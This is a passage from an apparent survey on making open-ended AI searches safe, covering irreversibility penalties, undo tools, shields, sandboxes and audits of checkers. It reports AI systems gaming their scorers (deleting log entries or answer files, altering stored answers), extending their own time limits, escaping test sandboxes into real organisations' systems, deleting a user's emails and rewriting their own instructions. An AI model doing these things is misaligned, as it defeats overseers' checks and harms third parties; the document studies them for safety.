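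The strength of the penalty, λ, has to be chosen carefully. Turner and colleagues raised it to 0.1 in their main experiments. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty didn't start until 1.1 million steps into training, because the program first had to learn the auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues note that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

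Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that unlocks a door can pursue more goals, and the formula penalises that gain as much as an equal loss. Relative reachability ignores gains, which suits a search for new possibilities better. But Krakovna and colleagues found a drawback when they tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, agents whose penalty ignored gains generally disabled the switch, while those whose penalty counted every change left it alone.

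### One-way doors and the novelty bonus

Suppose a building has 50 rooms. The agent can move freely among 10 of them, and the other 40 lie behind a door that opens only one way. A strict ban on irreversible steps limits exploration to the first 10 rooms, or 20% of the total. If all the rooms are harmless, the collateral loss is 80%.

A penalty leaves the choice to the agent. If the 40 rooms connect with one another, going through the door puts 10 of the 50 rooms out of reach, so d is 0.2. If each new room brings a novelty bonus of 1, the agent can gain 40 by going through. With β at 10, the penalty is only 2, so it goes. With β at 300, the penalty is 60, so it stays where it is.

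The same calculation can favour a disaster. A robot that breaks at the foot of a staircase can no longer reach any other room, so d is 0.98. With β at 10, the penalty is 9.8, and a bonus of 15 for such an unfamiliar event would outweigh it. If the bonuses could never total more than 40, setting β at 50 would solve the problem, because the penalty would be 10 for the door and 49 for the wreck. But an open-ended search keeps producing new bonuses, so the designer has to cap their total or use a ban for the worst cases.

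Both a ban and a penalty also depend on irreversibility being a good sign of harm, but some harmful steps can be undone, and some irreversible steps are harmless or even necessary. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette, which a strict ban would forbid however much somebody wanted the omelette. A search that prints and tests machine parts uses up material with every candidate, so a strict ban would stop it before the first test.

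The opposite error, treating a permanent step as reversible, is more dangerous. Suppose an agent posts a password in a public chat and then deletes the message. If the program's description of the state covers only the messages, the program counts the step as undone because the chat is back to how it was, but anyone who read the password still knows it.

The cliff experiment contains a small example of this error. An agent that falls goes straight back to the start. If it falls from the square diagonally next to the start, it can return to that square in two moves, so with K at 2 the program can record the fall as reversible.

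### Undo for software agents

Software seems the easiest place to make steps reversible, because a program can save a copy of a file before changing it. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an agent can always cut its own context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 with any form of rollback, and even fewer with a method for undoing outside effects.

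Several systems can now undo an agent's actions, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these in reverse order if something fails, while STRATUS keeps a stack of past actions that an "undo agent" can revert. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. In a novelty-driven search, remembering failures also keeps a repeated mistake from looking new.

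A self-modifying agent, such as those in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, needs to undo changes to itself. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model can write a procedure that does this. They gave the model 600 tasks that involved changing an agent's settings, tools or files, and it produced 478 useful changes. Their program applied each change to many different starting configurations, ran the model's undo procedure and checked whether the original configuration came back. The procedure failed this test for 197 of the changes (41%).

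When the model could use a richer set of undo commands and make up to four attempts, it found working undo procedures for 180 of the 197 useful changes that had lacked one. These repairs would have reduced the share of useful changes rejected by a rule requiring a tested undo procedure from 41% to 3.6% (17 of 478).

Saving a copy worked better still where it was possible. Sah and colleagues also tested whether a program could remove an old change after later changes to other parts of the agent. Restoring saved copies of the affected parts succeeded in all 300 cases, and the generated procedures succeeded in 243. When the later changes affected the same parts, saved copies succeeded in 159 cases and the generated procedures in 131. None of these tests covered effects outside the agent, such as a request sent to another company's service.

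In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that software agents can call into five classes by their outside effects, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) as irreversible. These draft labels depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the other 73 were more severe.

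They treat an action as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The deleted password fails the last condition, because restoring a backup would not make anyone who had read it forget it.

Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

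Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of agents at work, to see where the agents would have had to stop for approval. In 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the rules would have stopped it every time. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped it in 18. Their rules would have stopped the other 11 because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

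The drawback is frequent interruptions. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. The simpler rule did no better, with 118. A search that tests thousands of candidates can't wait for a person that often, so it would have to run most of them in an isolated environment where their actions have no outside effects.

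## Restricting the available actions and isolating the search

When a search can't wait for a person to approve each risky step, its designer can still rule out many of those steps in advance. The designer can leave dangerous commands out of the language that candidates use, block an action just before the agent takes it, or run the whole search on a computer with no outside connection. Each of these limits depends on somebody having foreseen the danger or closed every route to it.

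### Leaving dangerous candidates out of the language

Suppose a search builds programs for a cleaning robot from four commands: go forward, turn left, turn right and wait. The language has no command for speed, so no program can make the robot go too fast, and nobody has to check for it. But "go forward" is dangerous at the top of a staircase. A restricted language prevents harms caused by a command itself, but not harms that depend on where the robot is.

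The number of programs a restriction removes is a poor measure of how much it limits what the robot can do. The four commands make 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, ten-step programs. Removing "turn left" leaves 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is 94% fewer. But three right turns make a left turn, so with enough steps the robot can still reach every place it could before.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes a controller trained to operate the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this strained the reactor mechanically. The physicists were impressed and asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained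 it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without them. The team added this restriction only after the reactor had been strained, because no engineer would have used the coils that way and nobody had thought to forbid it.

A restriction can also improve a search. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, looked for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The researchers noticed that some of its best programs treated certain rearrangements of a point as identical. They limited the search to sets with that symmetry and quickly found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years. But they learned about the symmetry from the less restricted search, and would have had to guess which restriction to impose if they had started with one.

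A fixed set of parts doesn't guarantee the expected results either. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optics experiments from the equipment in the laboratory. Krenn gave it resources that should have allowed at most nine dimensions of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. A week later it had found a ten-dimensional state, using a technique that Krenn didn't know existed. The surprise was welcome in physics, but a designer who thinks a set of parts is too limited to make anything dangerous may be wrong in the same way. Krenn's program also added useful assemblies to its set of parts during the search.

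### Blocking moves with a shield

When an action's danger depends on the situation, the program has to check each action as it comes up. An action mask is a list of the actions that the agent may take in its current state. The simplest mask rules out only actions that cause harm immediately, so the agent may still reach a state where no safe action is left. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, avoid this by using a model of the environment to work out in advance which actions are safe, and they call the result a shield.

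Consider a robot that moves one square at a time on this floor:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | dry | wet | stairwell |
| B | dry | dry | dry | dry |

On the wet square, the robot may slide into the stairwell whatever it tries to do. The program computes the shield by working backwards from the harm:

1. It marks the stairwell, A4, as lost.
2. It looks for squares where every action might lead to a lost square. A3 is one, so it marks A3 as well.
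3. It repeats the search. Every other square has at least one safe move, so it marks nothing more.
4. It blocks every move that might lead from an unmarked square to a marked one. These are right from A2, up from B3 and up from B4.

A mask that looked only one step ahead would have stopped the robot at B4 but let it onto the wet square. The shield blocks 3 of the 15 moves available in the six unmarked squares. It also keeps the robot out of A3, where standing does no damage, so the robot loses access to one of seven harmless squares, or 14%.

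Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before a simple overflow check would be triggered.

A shield can also act after the agent has chosen, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. It then has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

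Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four settings they tried. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the replacement rule mattered, and only the agent that could offer three choices in order of preference, with no penalty for blocked ones, found the best route.

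These tests measured reward rather than variety, but shields have a clear advantage over penalties in open-ended search because they work no matter how large the novelty bonus gets, as long as the model of the environment is correct.

That condition is hard to meet in a search for the unfamiliar. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the environment does something the model rules out, their method counts the shield as having succeeded, and the shield stops blocking actions. This is reasonable in a proof about environments that match the model, but on a real machine the designer should add a rule that stops the agent when the environment violates the model.

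### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that forbids every action that could lead to an accident often leaves an agent with few choices, so many newer shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The user sets a threshold, and the shield forbids actions whose risk exceeds it. If the robot slides off the wet square 10% of the time, stepping onto it has a risk of 10%, so a 5% threshold forbids the step and a 20% threshold allows it. If the risk of every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

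Such a threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. A robot that crosses the wet square ten times has a 65% chance of falling at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the 10% risk of each crossing is within the 20% limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem with shields that take the agent's history into account. It reports that these were usually the most permissive of the shields that achieved the required safety, and that shields without memory often allowed considerably fewer actions. However, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem to check an action.

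Often nobody knows the probabilities in advance. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent estimate them while it explores, provided it already knows where each move can lead. Suppose the data so far put the risk of the wet square between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the square. The robot then collects no data there, so the range never narrows, even if the true risk is only 10%. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the square, so the robot can collect data but risks falling. Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly cautious shield can in the extreme prevent any exploration. This is a serious problem for open-ended search, because the least familiar places have the widest ranges.

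Two other studies show how much a shield's design matters. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested two shields on groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. With the better shield, the agents had no collisions and still performed well at reaching their targets. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) covers agents whose sensors can misread the situation. Its shield needs an entry for each set of states the agent might be in. Ten possible readings give about 1,000 sets and 20 give about a million, so the method suits small models best.

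The share of actions a shield allows is also a weak measure of how much it limits a search. In the building with a one-way door, blocking one move would close off 40 of the 50 rooms.

### A person who blocks and a program that takes over

A person can often see an accident coming without a formal model. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning agent play slowed-down Atari games. When the agent was about to do something forbidden, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over and supervised the agent at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. The experimenters set it to block in doubtful cases, accepting some unnecessary blocks to miss fewer accidents.

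Each game had one forbidden outcome: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level of *Road Runner*. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 of these accidents in each game. Supervised agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 5,000 deaths per million frames to 100.

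The deaths in *Road Runner* were hard to stop because the agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The scene there looked different from the rest of the game, which presumably caused the Blocker to make mistakes, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The experimenters then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

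A novelty search would probably find such gaps sooner, because it rewards reaching situations unlike earlier ones. Dharna and colleagues describe something similar in Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to collect varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers can find its weaknesses. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier scoring how unsafe each response was labelled safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. A judge that compared responses instead of scoring them was harder to exploit.

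The Blocker also has to stay on permanently. Saunders and colleagues tried removing the blocks after the human phase while keeping large penalties, and the agents never entirely stopped causing accidents. In *Pong*, the accidents continued because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

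The main obstacle is the amount of human work, which Saunders and colleagues estimate with a formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time C is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted accident, and N is the number of accident examples that the Blocker needs. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, with falls from ledges as the forbidden outcome, the estimated time was at least a year.

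These figures cover one kind of accident per game, and only accidents that a person can prevent at the last moment. An open-ended search may keep producing new kinds of accident, each needing its own examples, so the supervision might never end.

### Isolating a search that writes code

A program can do too many things for anyone to list the safe ones, so designers usually run an entire code-writing search in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, networks and computing power.

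*The AI Scientist* (2024) shows the risks of a weak sandbox. In this system, a language model proposes machine learning research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes papers about them. In one run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments hit the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. According to Dharna and colleagues, one such edit would have raised the limit from two hours to four. *The AI Scientist* recommends strict isolation, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the advice because the system still had minimal direct sandboxing.

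Other designers have set such limits where the search can't change them. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes research agents that choose their own time limits, up to a fixed maximum. In *MuninAI* (2026), the surrounding program decides which code needs the sandbox, because the language model has an incentive to give whichever answer is easiest for it. The sandbox blocks network access and software installation, makes files read-only except in one working folder, and caps memory, processes and time. It starts before the code loads its first library, because loading a library runs code.

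*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that by default allows network access while it installs software and collects data, then cuts the connection before the experiment starts. Each experiment gets 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, five to ten minutes to run. Before the experiment's code runs, a checker rejects it if it contains forbidden operations. This check misses any operation left off the forbidden list, so the system also checks imported libraries against a list of permitted ones.

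The self-modifying agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and could not change the host computer. The experimenters recorded every change and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But when a side experiment rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, one agent got a perfect score by removing the log entries that the scoring program relied on. It did this despite an instruction to leave those entries alone. The experimenters had hidden the scoring code because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

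A sandbox could not have prevented that edit, because the agent was allowed to change its own code. In a more serious case, reported by Dharna and colleagues, a FunSearch program altered the stored answer that the evaluator used for comparison. Keeping the evaluator and its answers in a separate environment would protect against this sort of tampering, but a program could still exploit a badly designed score.

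### When the isolation fails

Anthropic describes four failures of isolation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during tests of its Claude models' ability to attack computer systems, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

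The open connection would have exposed a novelty search just as much as it exposed these security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests. The company found the first three incidents in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. Checking every route to the internet from inside the sandbox before the tests began might have revealed the open connection.

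Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, but its later analysis was less favourable. The model that published the package kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Telling an agent that it has no internet access is therefore no substitute for cutting the connection, and if the statement is false, it may lead the agent to treat real systems as legitimate targets.

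Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but correct configuration isn't always enough. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

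### What an isolated search can't find

Isolation also removes useful tools. *The AI Scientist* recommends an exception to its network restrictions for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, which the system uses to look up earlier work. Without such a source, a system searching for new ideas can't check whether somebody has already published them. The same paper reports some benefits from the lack of guardrails. For example, the system noticed and fixed the same error without help in every successful run.

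Other losses are harder to see. If a search has to download all its data before the experiments begin, it can't follow up a result if doing so requires other data. If it can use only approved software libraries, it will miss methods that need others. A time limit also acts as a hidden minimal criterion, because an idea that needs three hours of computing fails a two-hour limit however good it is.

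Nobody seems to have measured how much variety a code-writing search loses to its sandbox. An experimenter could measure this without opening the network by comparing runs with and without a saved copy of a data source. This would work for a library of papers, but not for a live service whose responses depend on what the search sends it.

### Results that leave the sandbox

Isolation no longer protects anyone once someone copies a result out of the isolated environment and uses it. A program that ran safely without a network may contain instructions that run only when a network is available. *MuninAI* labels each piece of code by whether the system ran it or only checked it without running it, but warns that even a successful run doesn't show that the result is correct.

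Evolution can also produce candidates that behave differently when they are tested. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment by Wilke and others on self-copying computer programs. The experimenters tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying there. The programs couldn't reason about the test, so this kind of evasion doesn't require an intelligent agent.

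People have good reason to take results out of the sandbox. The best agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* evolved with one language model but also worked with a newer one, solving 59.5% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. A design that transfers this well is useful to other developers, but any hidden flaw in it may transfer too. The experimenters chose not to use the agents in real software projects, but the sandbox can't stop anyone who later obtains the code from doing so.

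## Checking whether the limits held and combining them

Every limit described so far relies on a check, such as a pass-or-fail test, a cost signal, a shield's model or a sandbox's settings. All checks are sometimes wrong, and a search that tests hundreds of thousands of candidates will run into many of these errors.

### How many unsafe candidates get through

Suppose a search tests 500,000 candidates, 2% of them are unsafe, and the checker misses 0.1% of the unsafe ones:

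500,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 10

The search tests 10,000 unsafe candidates, and 10 of them pass the checker. If the checker runs only after each test, all 10,000 have already had a chance to do damage. The 10 that pass can also enter the archive and become parents.

The true number can be much higher, because the calculation treats misses as independent. The offspring of a missed candidate will often have the same flaw and pass for the same reason. Suppose each missed candidate has three offspring, and half of them inherit both the flaw and the feature that caused the checker to miss it. The 10 misses then lead to 15 more in the next generation and about 577 in the tenth.

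Novelty selection adds to the problem because it can reward the errors that hide a violation. For example, a robot's position sensor might break when the robot hits a wall, and report that it stopped 40 metres outside the building. A check for positions close to a wall would miss the collision, and the false position would earn the highest novelty score in the population, so the search would breed from that robot.

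The two percentages can also change during the run. The 0.1% miss rate probably comes from tests on candidates like the early ones, and a novelty search keeps moving away from those. If 10% of the last 100,000 candidates are unsafe and the checker misses 2% of them, 200 unsafe candidates pass, compared with 8 from the first 400,000.

### Programs that got past their checkers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' accounts by Lehman and colleagues, includes a case in which one candidate disabled the checker for all the others. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the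 scoring function gave every candidate full marks. In the calculation above, this would raise the miss rate from 0.1% to 100%.

The collection also describes how the researcher, Ofria, dealt with the self-copying programs that stopped copying when they detected a test. Ofria first changed the test so that its inputs looked like those of the normal environment. Copying rates kept rising, because programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ten tests would have reduced that chance to about 0.1%, but they would also have favoured programs that sped up more rarely. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

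While a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token, and these can take up as much memory as the model itself. To save memory, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that choose which results to delete, and scored them by how well the model then did on a set of reading tasks. In two of four runs, the best program deleted nothing, so it scored 95.6, the same as the model without any deletion. A mutation had removed a few characters from the line that selects what to keep, and the evaluator didn't check how much was left. With that line repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 in a full test.

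The same fault did more damage in a longer run. By round 1,073, the search had found a good program that scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything had replaced it as the best, and the search did not retain the earlier program. This time the mutation changed code that a comment marked as off limits, but the search software didn't enforce the comment.

Stronger models may produce more of these programs. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write programs to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. The best known total is about 2.636. Without a second check, the stronger of two models produced false scores above 10 billion. A separate AI reviewer, which inspected each program before it could become a parent, flagged about 8% of the stronger model's programs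 in one setup, 17% in another, and none of the weaker model's. These figures come from two runs per setup on one problem, so they are only early evidence of a trend.

The reviewer kept false scores out of the parent pool but did not raise the best valid score. The stronger model did equally well or slightly better without the reviewer, once impossible scores were removed afterwards. The weaker model also did better without the reviewer, which used part of a fixed amount of compute. A simple limit on possible scores would have caught the most extreme cheats with almost no extra compute, but it would have missed one with a reported score of 2.64.

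### An audit procedure

Inspecting a random sample of accepted candidates is unlikely to reveal these problems. In the opening example, at most about 490,000 candidates pass, and 10 of them are unsafe. A sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including any of the 10. Auditors have to look where mistakes are likely, and they need a better way to recognise them than the original checker.

Before the search starts, the designer should make the original checker hard to tamper with. The checker in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, rebuilds each program from source, runs it under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score, and stops all the agent's processes before calculating the result. The tests also rule out easy passes. For example, some programs given to an interpreter have to end in an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors fails.

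**A second checker whose results don't guide the search.** Even when a checker's code is hidden, a search guided by its scores can produce candidates that fool it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* agent that removed log entries couldn't see the scoring code, but Zhang and colleagues selected agents by score. It reached the maximum of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, while the best honest agent scored 1.67. Only the auditor should see the second checker's results, so that candidates gain nothing by misleading it. The reviewer in the circle experiment did not meet this condition, because its decisions determined which programs could become parents.

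Experimenters can also accidentally turn a hidden checker into a selection rule by discarding every run that fails the audit and starting again. If each unsafe run has a 10% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. The report on the final run should therefore mention all the failed runs.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating by coding agents, compares several second checks: tests the agent hasn't seen, AI judges, detection of changes to the test files, and human review. It found that the best automated method depends on whether the user wants to limit the errors that cheating causes or find every instance of cheating. A safety audit needs to find every instance, so it should tolerate more false alarms.

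An auditor can test the checker by remeasuring samples from the boundary and the extremes. If a rule limits a robot's speed to 0.3 metres per second, for example, the auditor can use a better instrument to remeasure robots that the checker measured at between 0.28 and 0.32. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar test. Its developers start with a correct sequence of actions, make changes known to keep it valid or make it invalid, and see whether the checker classifies each result correctly.

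Boundary samples would have missed the program that deleted nothing, because it was at the top of the ranking. The auditor should also inspect the highest scores, the most novel candidates and any sudden jump. In training experiments with an early version of the *Gaia2* checker, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, and this overwhelmed the AI judge until it accepted wrong answers. So outputs that become much longer or stranger during a run are worth checking by hand.

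**Repeated runs from a shared starting point.** A single run may accept no unsafe candidates just by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time, then splitting it into several copies with different random seeds and measuring how far they diverge. An audit would mainly count how many copies go on to accept an unsafe candidate.

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) used such replays in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. They evolved programs to label numbers as small, large or neither, and only 3 of 1,000 runs found a perfect solution. For each of those three runs, they saved the whole population at every generation and restarted evolution 100 times from each saved copy. In one run, 1% of the replays from generation 38 succeeded, compared with 40% of those from generation 39, although the best score stayed at 75%. Someone who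 watched only the scores could also miss a similar jump in the chance of an unsafe result.

The method takes a lot of computation. Replaying the three runs took about 37,000 additional runs, although an auditor could start with widely spaced generations and add more only where the success rate changes. Poudel and colleagues allowed seven days on one processor for each of their long runs, so 100 full repeats would take almost two years of processor time. Even 100 clean replays don't rule out a problem, since an unsafe result with a 3% chance of occurring in each replay would be absent from all 100 about 5% of the time. Ferguson and Lalejini also point out that replays reveal little about an outcome that has never occurred.

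**Testing accepted candidates in combination.** Sheth and colleagues warn that components that are harmless on their own can cause harm when they interact. One accepted program might collect passwords for a legitimate backup, and another might publish any file in a shared folder. Each could pass alone, but together they would leak the passwords if the backup were saved in that folder. An archive of 1,000 programs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so the auditor can't test them all. It makes sense to start with combinations that users are likely to run together and with programs that share files, tools or equipment.

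### Layers and shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of unsafe candidates. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same candidate only 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Of 10,000 unsafe candidates, one would then pass both. But if the two checkers miss exactly the same candidates, the second adds nothing and 100 pass. The general formula is:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of A's misses that B also misses

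Combining checkers can lose most of its benefit if they share some of their blind spots. Suppose neither checker can detect a kind of danger that makes up 0.5% of the 10,000 unsafe candidates, and their other mistakes are independent. About 50 unsafe candidates then pass both checkers, and adding a third with the same blind spot would still leave about 50.

The two tests in the memory-saving search shared a flaw of this kind. The search first tested each program on a small sample of the reading tasks, then tested those that did well enough on a larger one. The program that deleted nothing scored about 96 on both tests, because both measured accuracy without counting the items it had kept. Poudel and colleagues fixed this by requiring the program to keep the right number of items and treating a violation as an invalid output instead of a low score.

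Layers should therefore use different kinds of evidence. One might inspect the code, another measure what the program does, and a third block all network access regardless of the first two results. A sandbox is useful because it doesn't depend on judging the candidate correctly, although isolation can fail too. Two AI judges built on the same language model are more likely to make the same mistakes.

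An experimenter can estimate how much the two checkers' misses overlap by running both on candidates already known to be unsafe. If each checker misses 100 of 10,000 candidates and they share 40 of those misses, they are far from independent, since independent checkers would share only about one. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 known unsafe candidates with no joint misses, but the result would apply only to dangers like those in the set.

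Additional layers also reject more safe candidates. If each of two checkers wrongly rejects 5% of them and the errors are independent, together they reject 9.75%. In the opening example, that would be about 48,000 of the 490,000 safe candidates, and variety would suffer more if most of those rejected were unusual. The experimenter has to measure this collateral loss for the whole set of layers, not for each one separately.

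### Fixed rules and rules that adapt

Sheth and colleagues argue that constraints on an open-ended system must adapt as the system and its surroundings change, because a rule that worked at the start may become useless later. They suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and adjust their thresholds as it explores. This is a reasonable answer to the changing error rates described above, since a checker that no one updates will eventually face candidates unlike any in its original tests.

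The objection to a changing rule is that it is harder to audit and can drift with the search. An auditor can apply a fixed rule to the whole archive at any time, but if the rule has changed 50 times, the auditor needs every version and a record of which one applied to each candidate. Small changes can also add up. Fifty revisions that each raise a speed limit by 2% would take it from 0.1 to about 0.27 metres per second, although no single revision looks important. The rising threshold in the swarm experiments had a related weakness because it depended on the population it was supposed to control.

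Two of the incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite support the objection at least as well as their own argument. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw platform started deleting a user's emails after it compressed its memory and lost the instruction to ask first. In the other, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The original rules failed because they were stored where the agent could lose or rewrite them, not because they had become outdated, so a fixed rule outside the agent's reach would probably have worked better.

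But a checker that never changes will keep any flaws the search finds. In GenProg, the self-copying programs and the memory-saving search, researchers had to change a test after candidates got past it. Sheth and colleagues accept that some principles may need to hold at all times.

The dispute is easier to settle if the harm limit is separate from the test that detects violations. The limit, such as a maximum collision speed, should stay fixed unless a person decides to change it. The test can change whenever someone finds a gap in it, as long as each new version still catches every known unsafe candidate and the auditor rechecks the archive with it. Automatic changes should only make the test stricter, though the results on strict criteria suggest that repeated tightening could block much of the search.

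### Whether outcomes are too contingent to constrain

Limits may also fail if the results of an open-ended search depend on so many accidents that nobody can predict how a change at the start will affect the outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues raise this possibility, citing the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that human-level intelligence would probably not appear if the history of life ran again. In that case, small changes to the starting conditions or incentives might have no reliable effect on safety.

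Their evidence, which includes the tame foxes and cane toads mentioned earlier, is mixed. People also bred wolves into friendly dogs, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The difference may be how much control people kept. Fox breeders could choose the parents in every generation, while nobody could choose which released toads reproduced. If so, the examples favour limits that act throughout a search over limits that act only at the start. But these are only a few cases, and breeding for one visible trait is easier than preventing every kind of harm.

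Biologists have found evidence on both sides too. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews cases in which separate species evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. Individual mutations are unpredictable, but some long-term patterns are predictable. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reports evidence for the other side from an experiment with reconstructed ancient proteins. If outcomes depend strongly on earlier events, predicting them would require complete knowledge of the conditions in each case.

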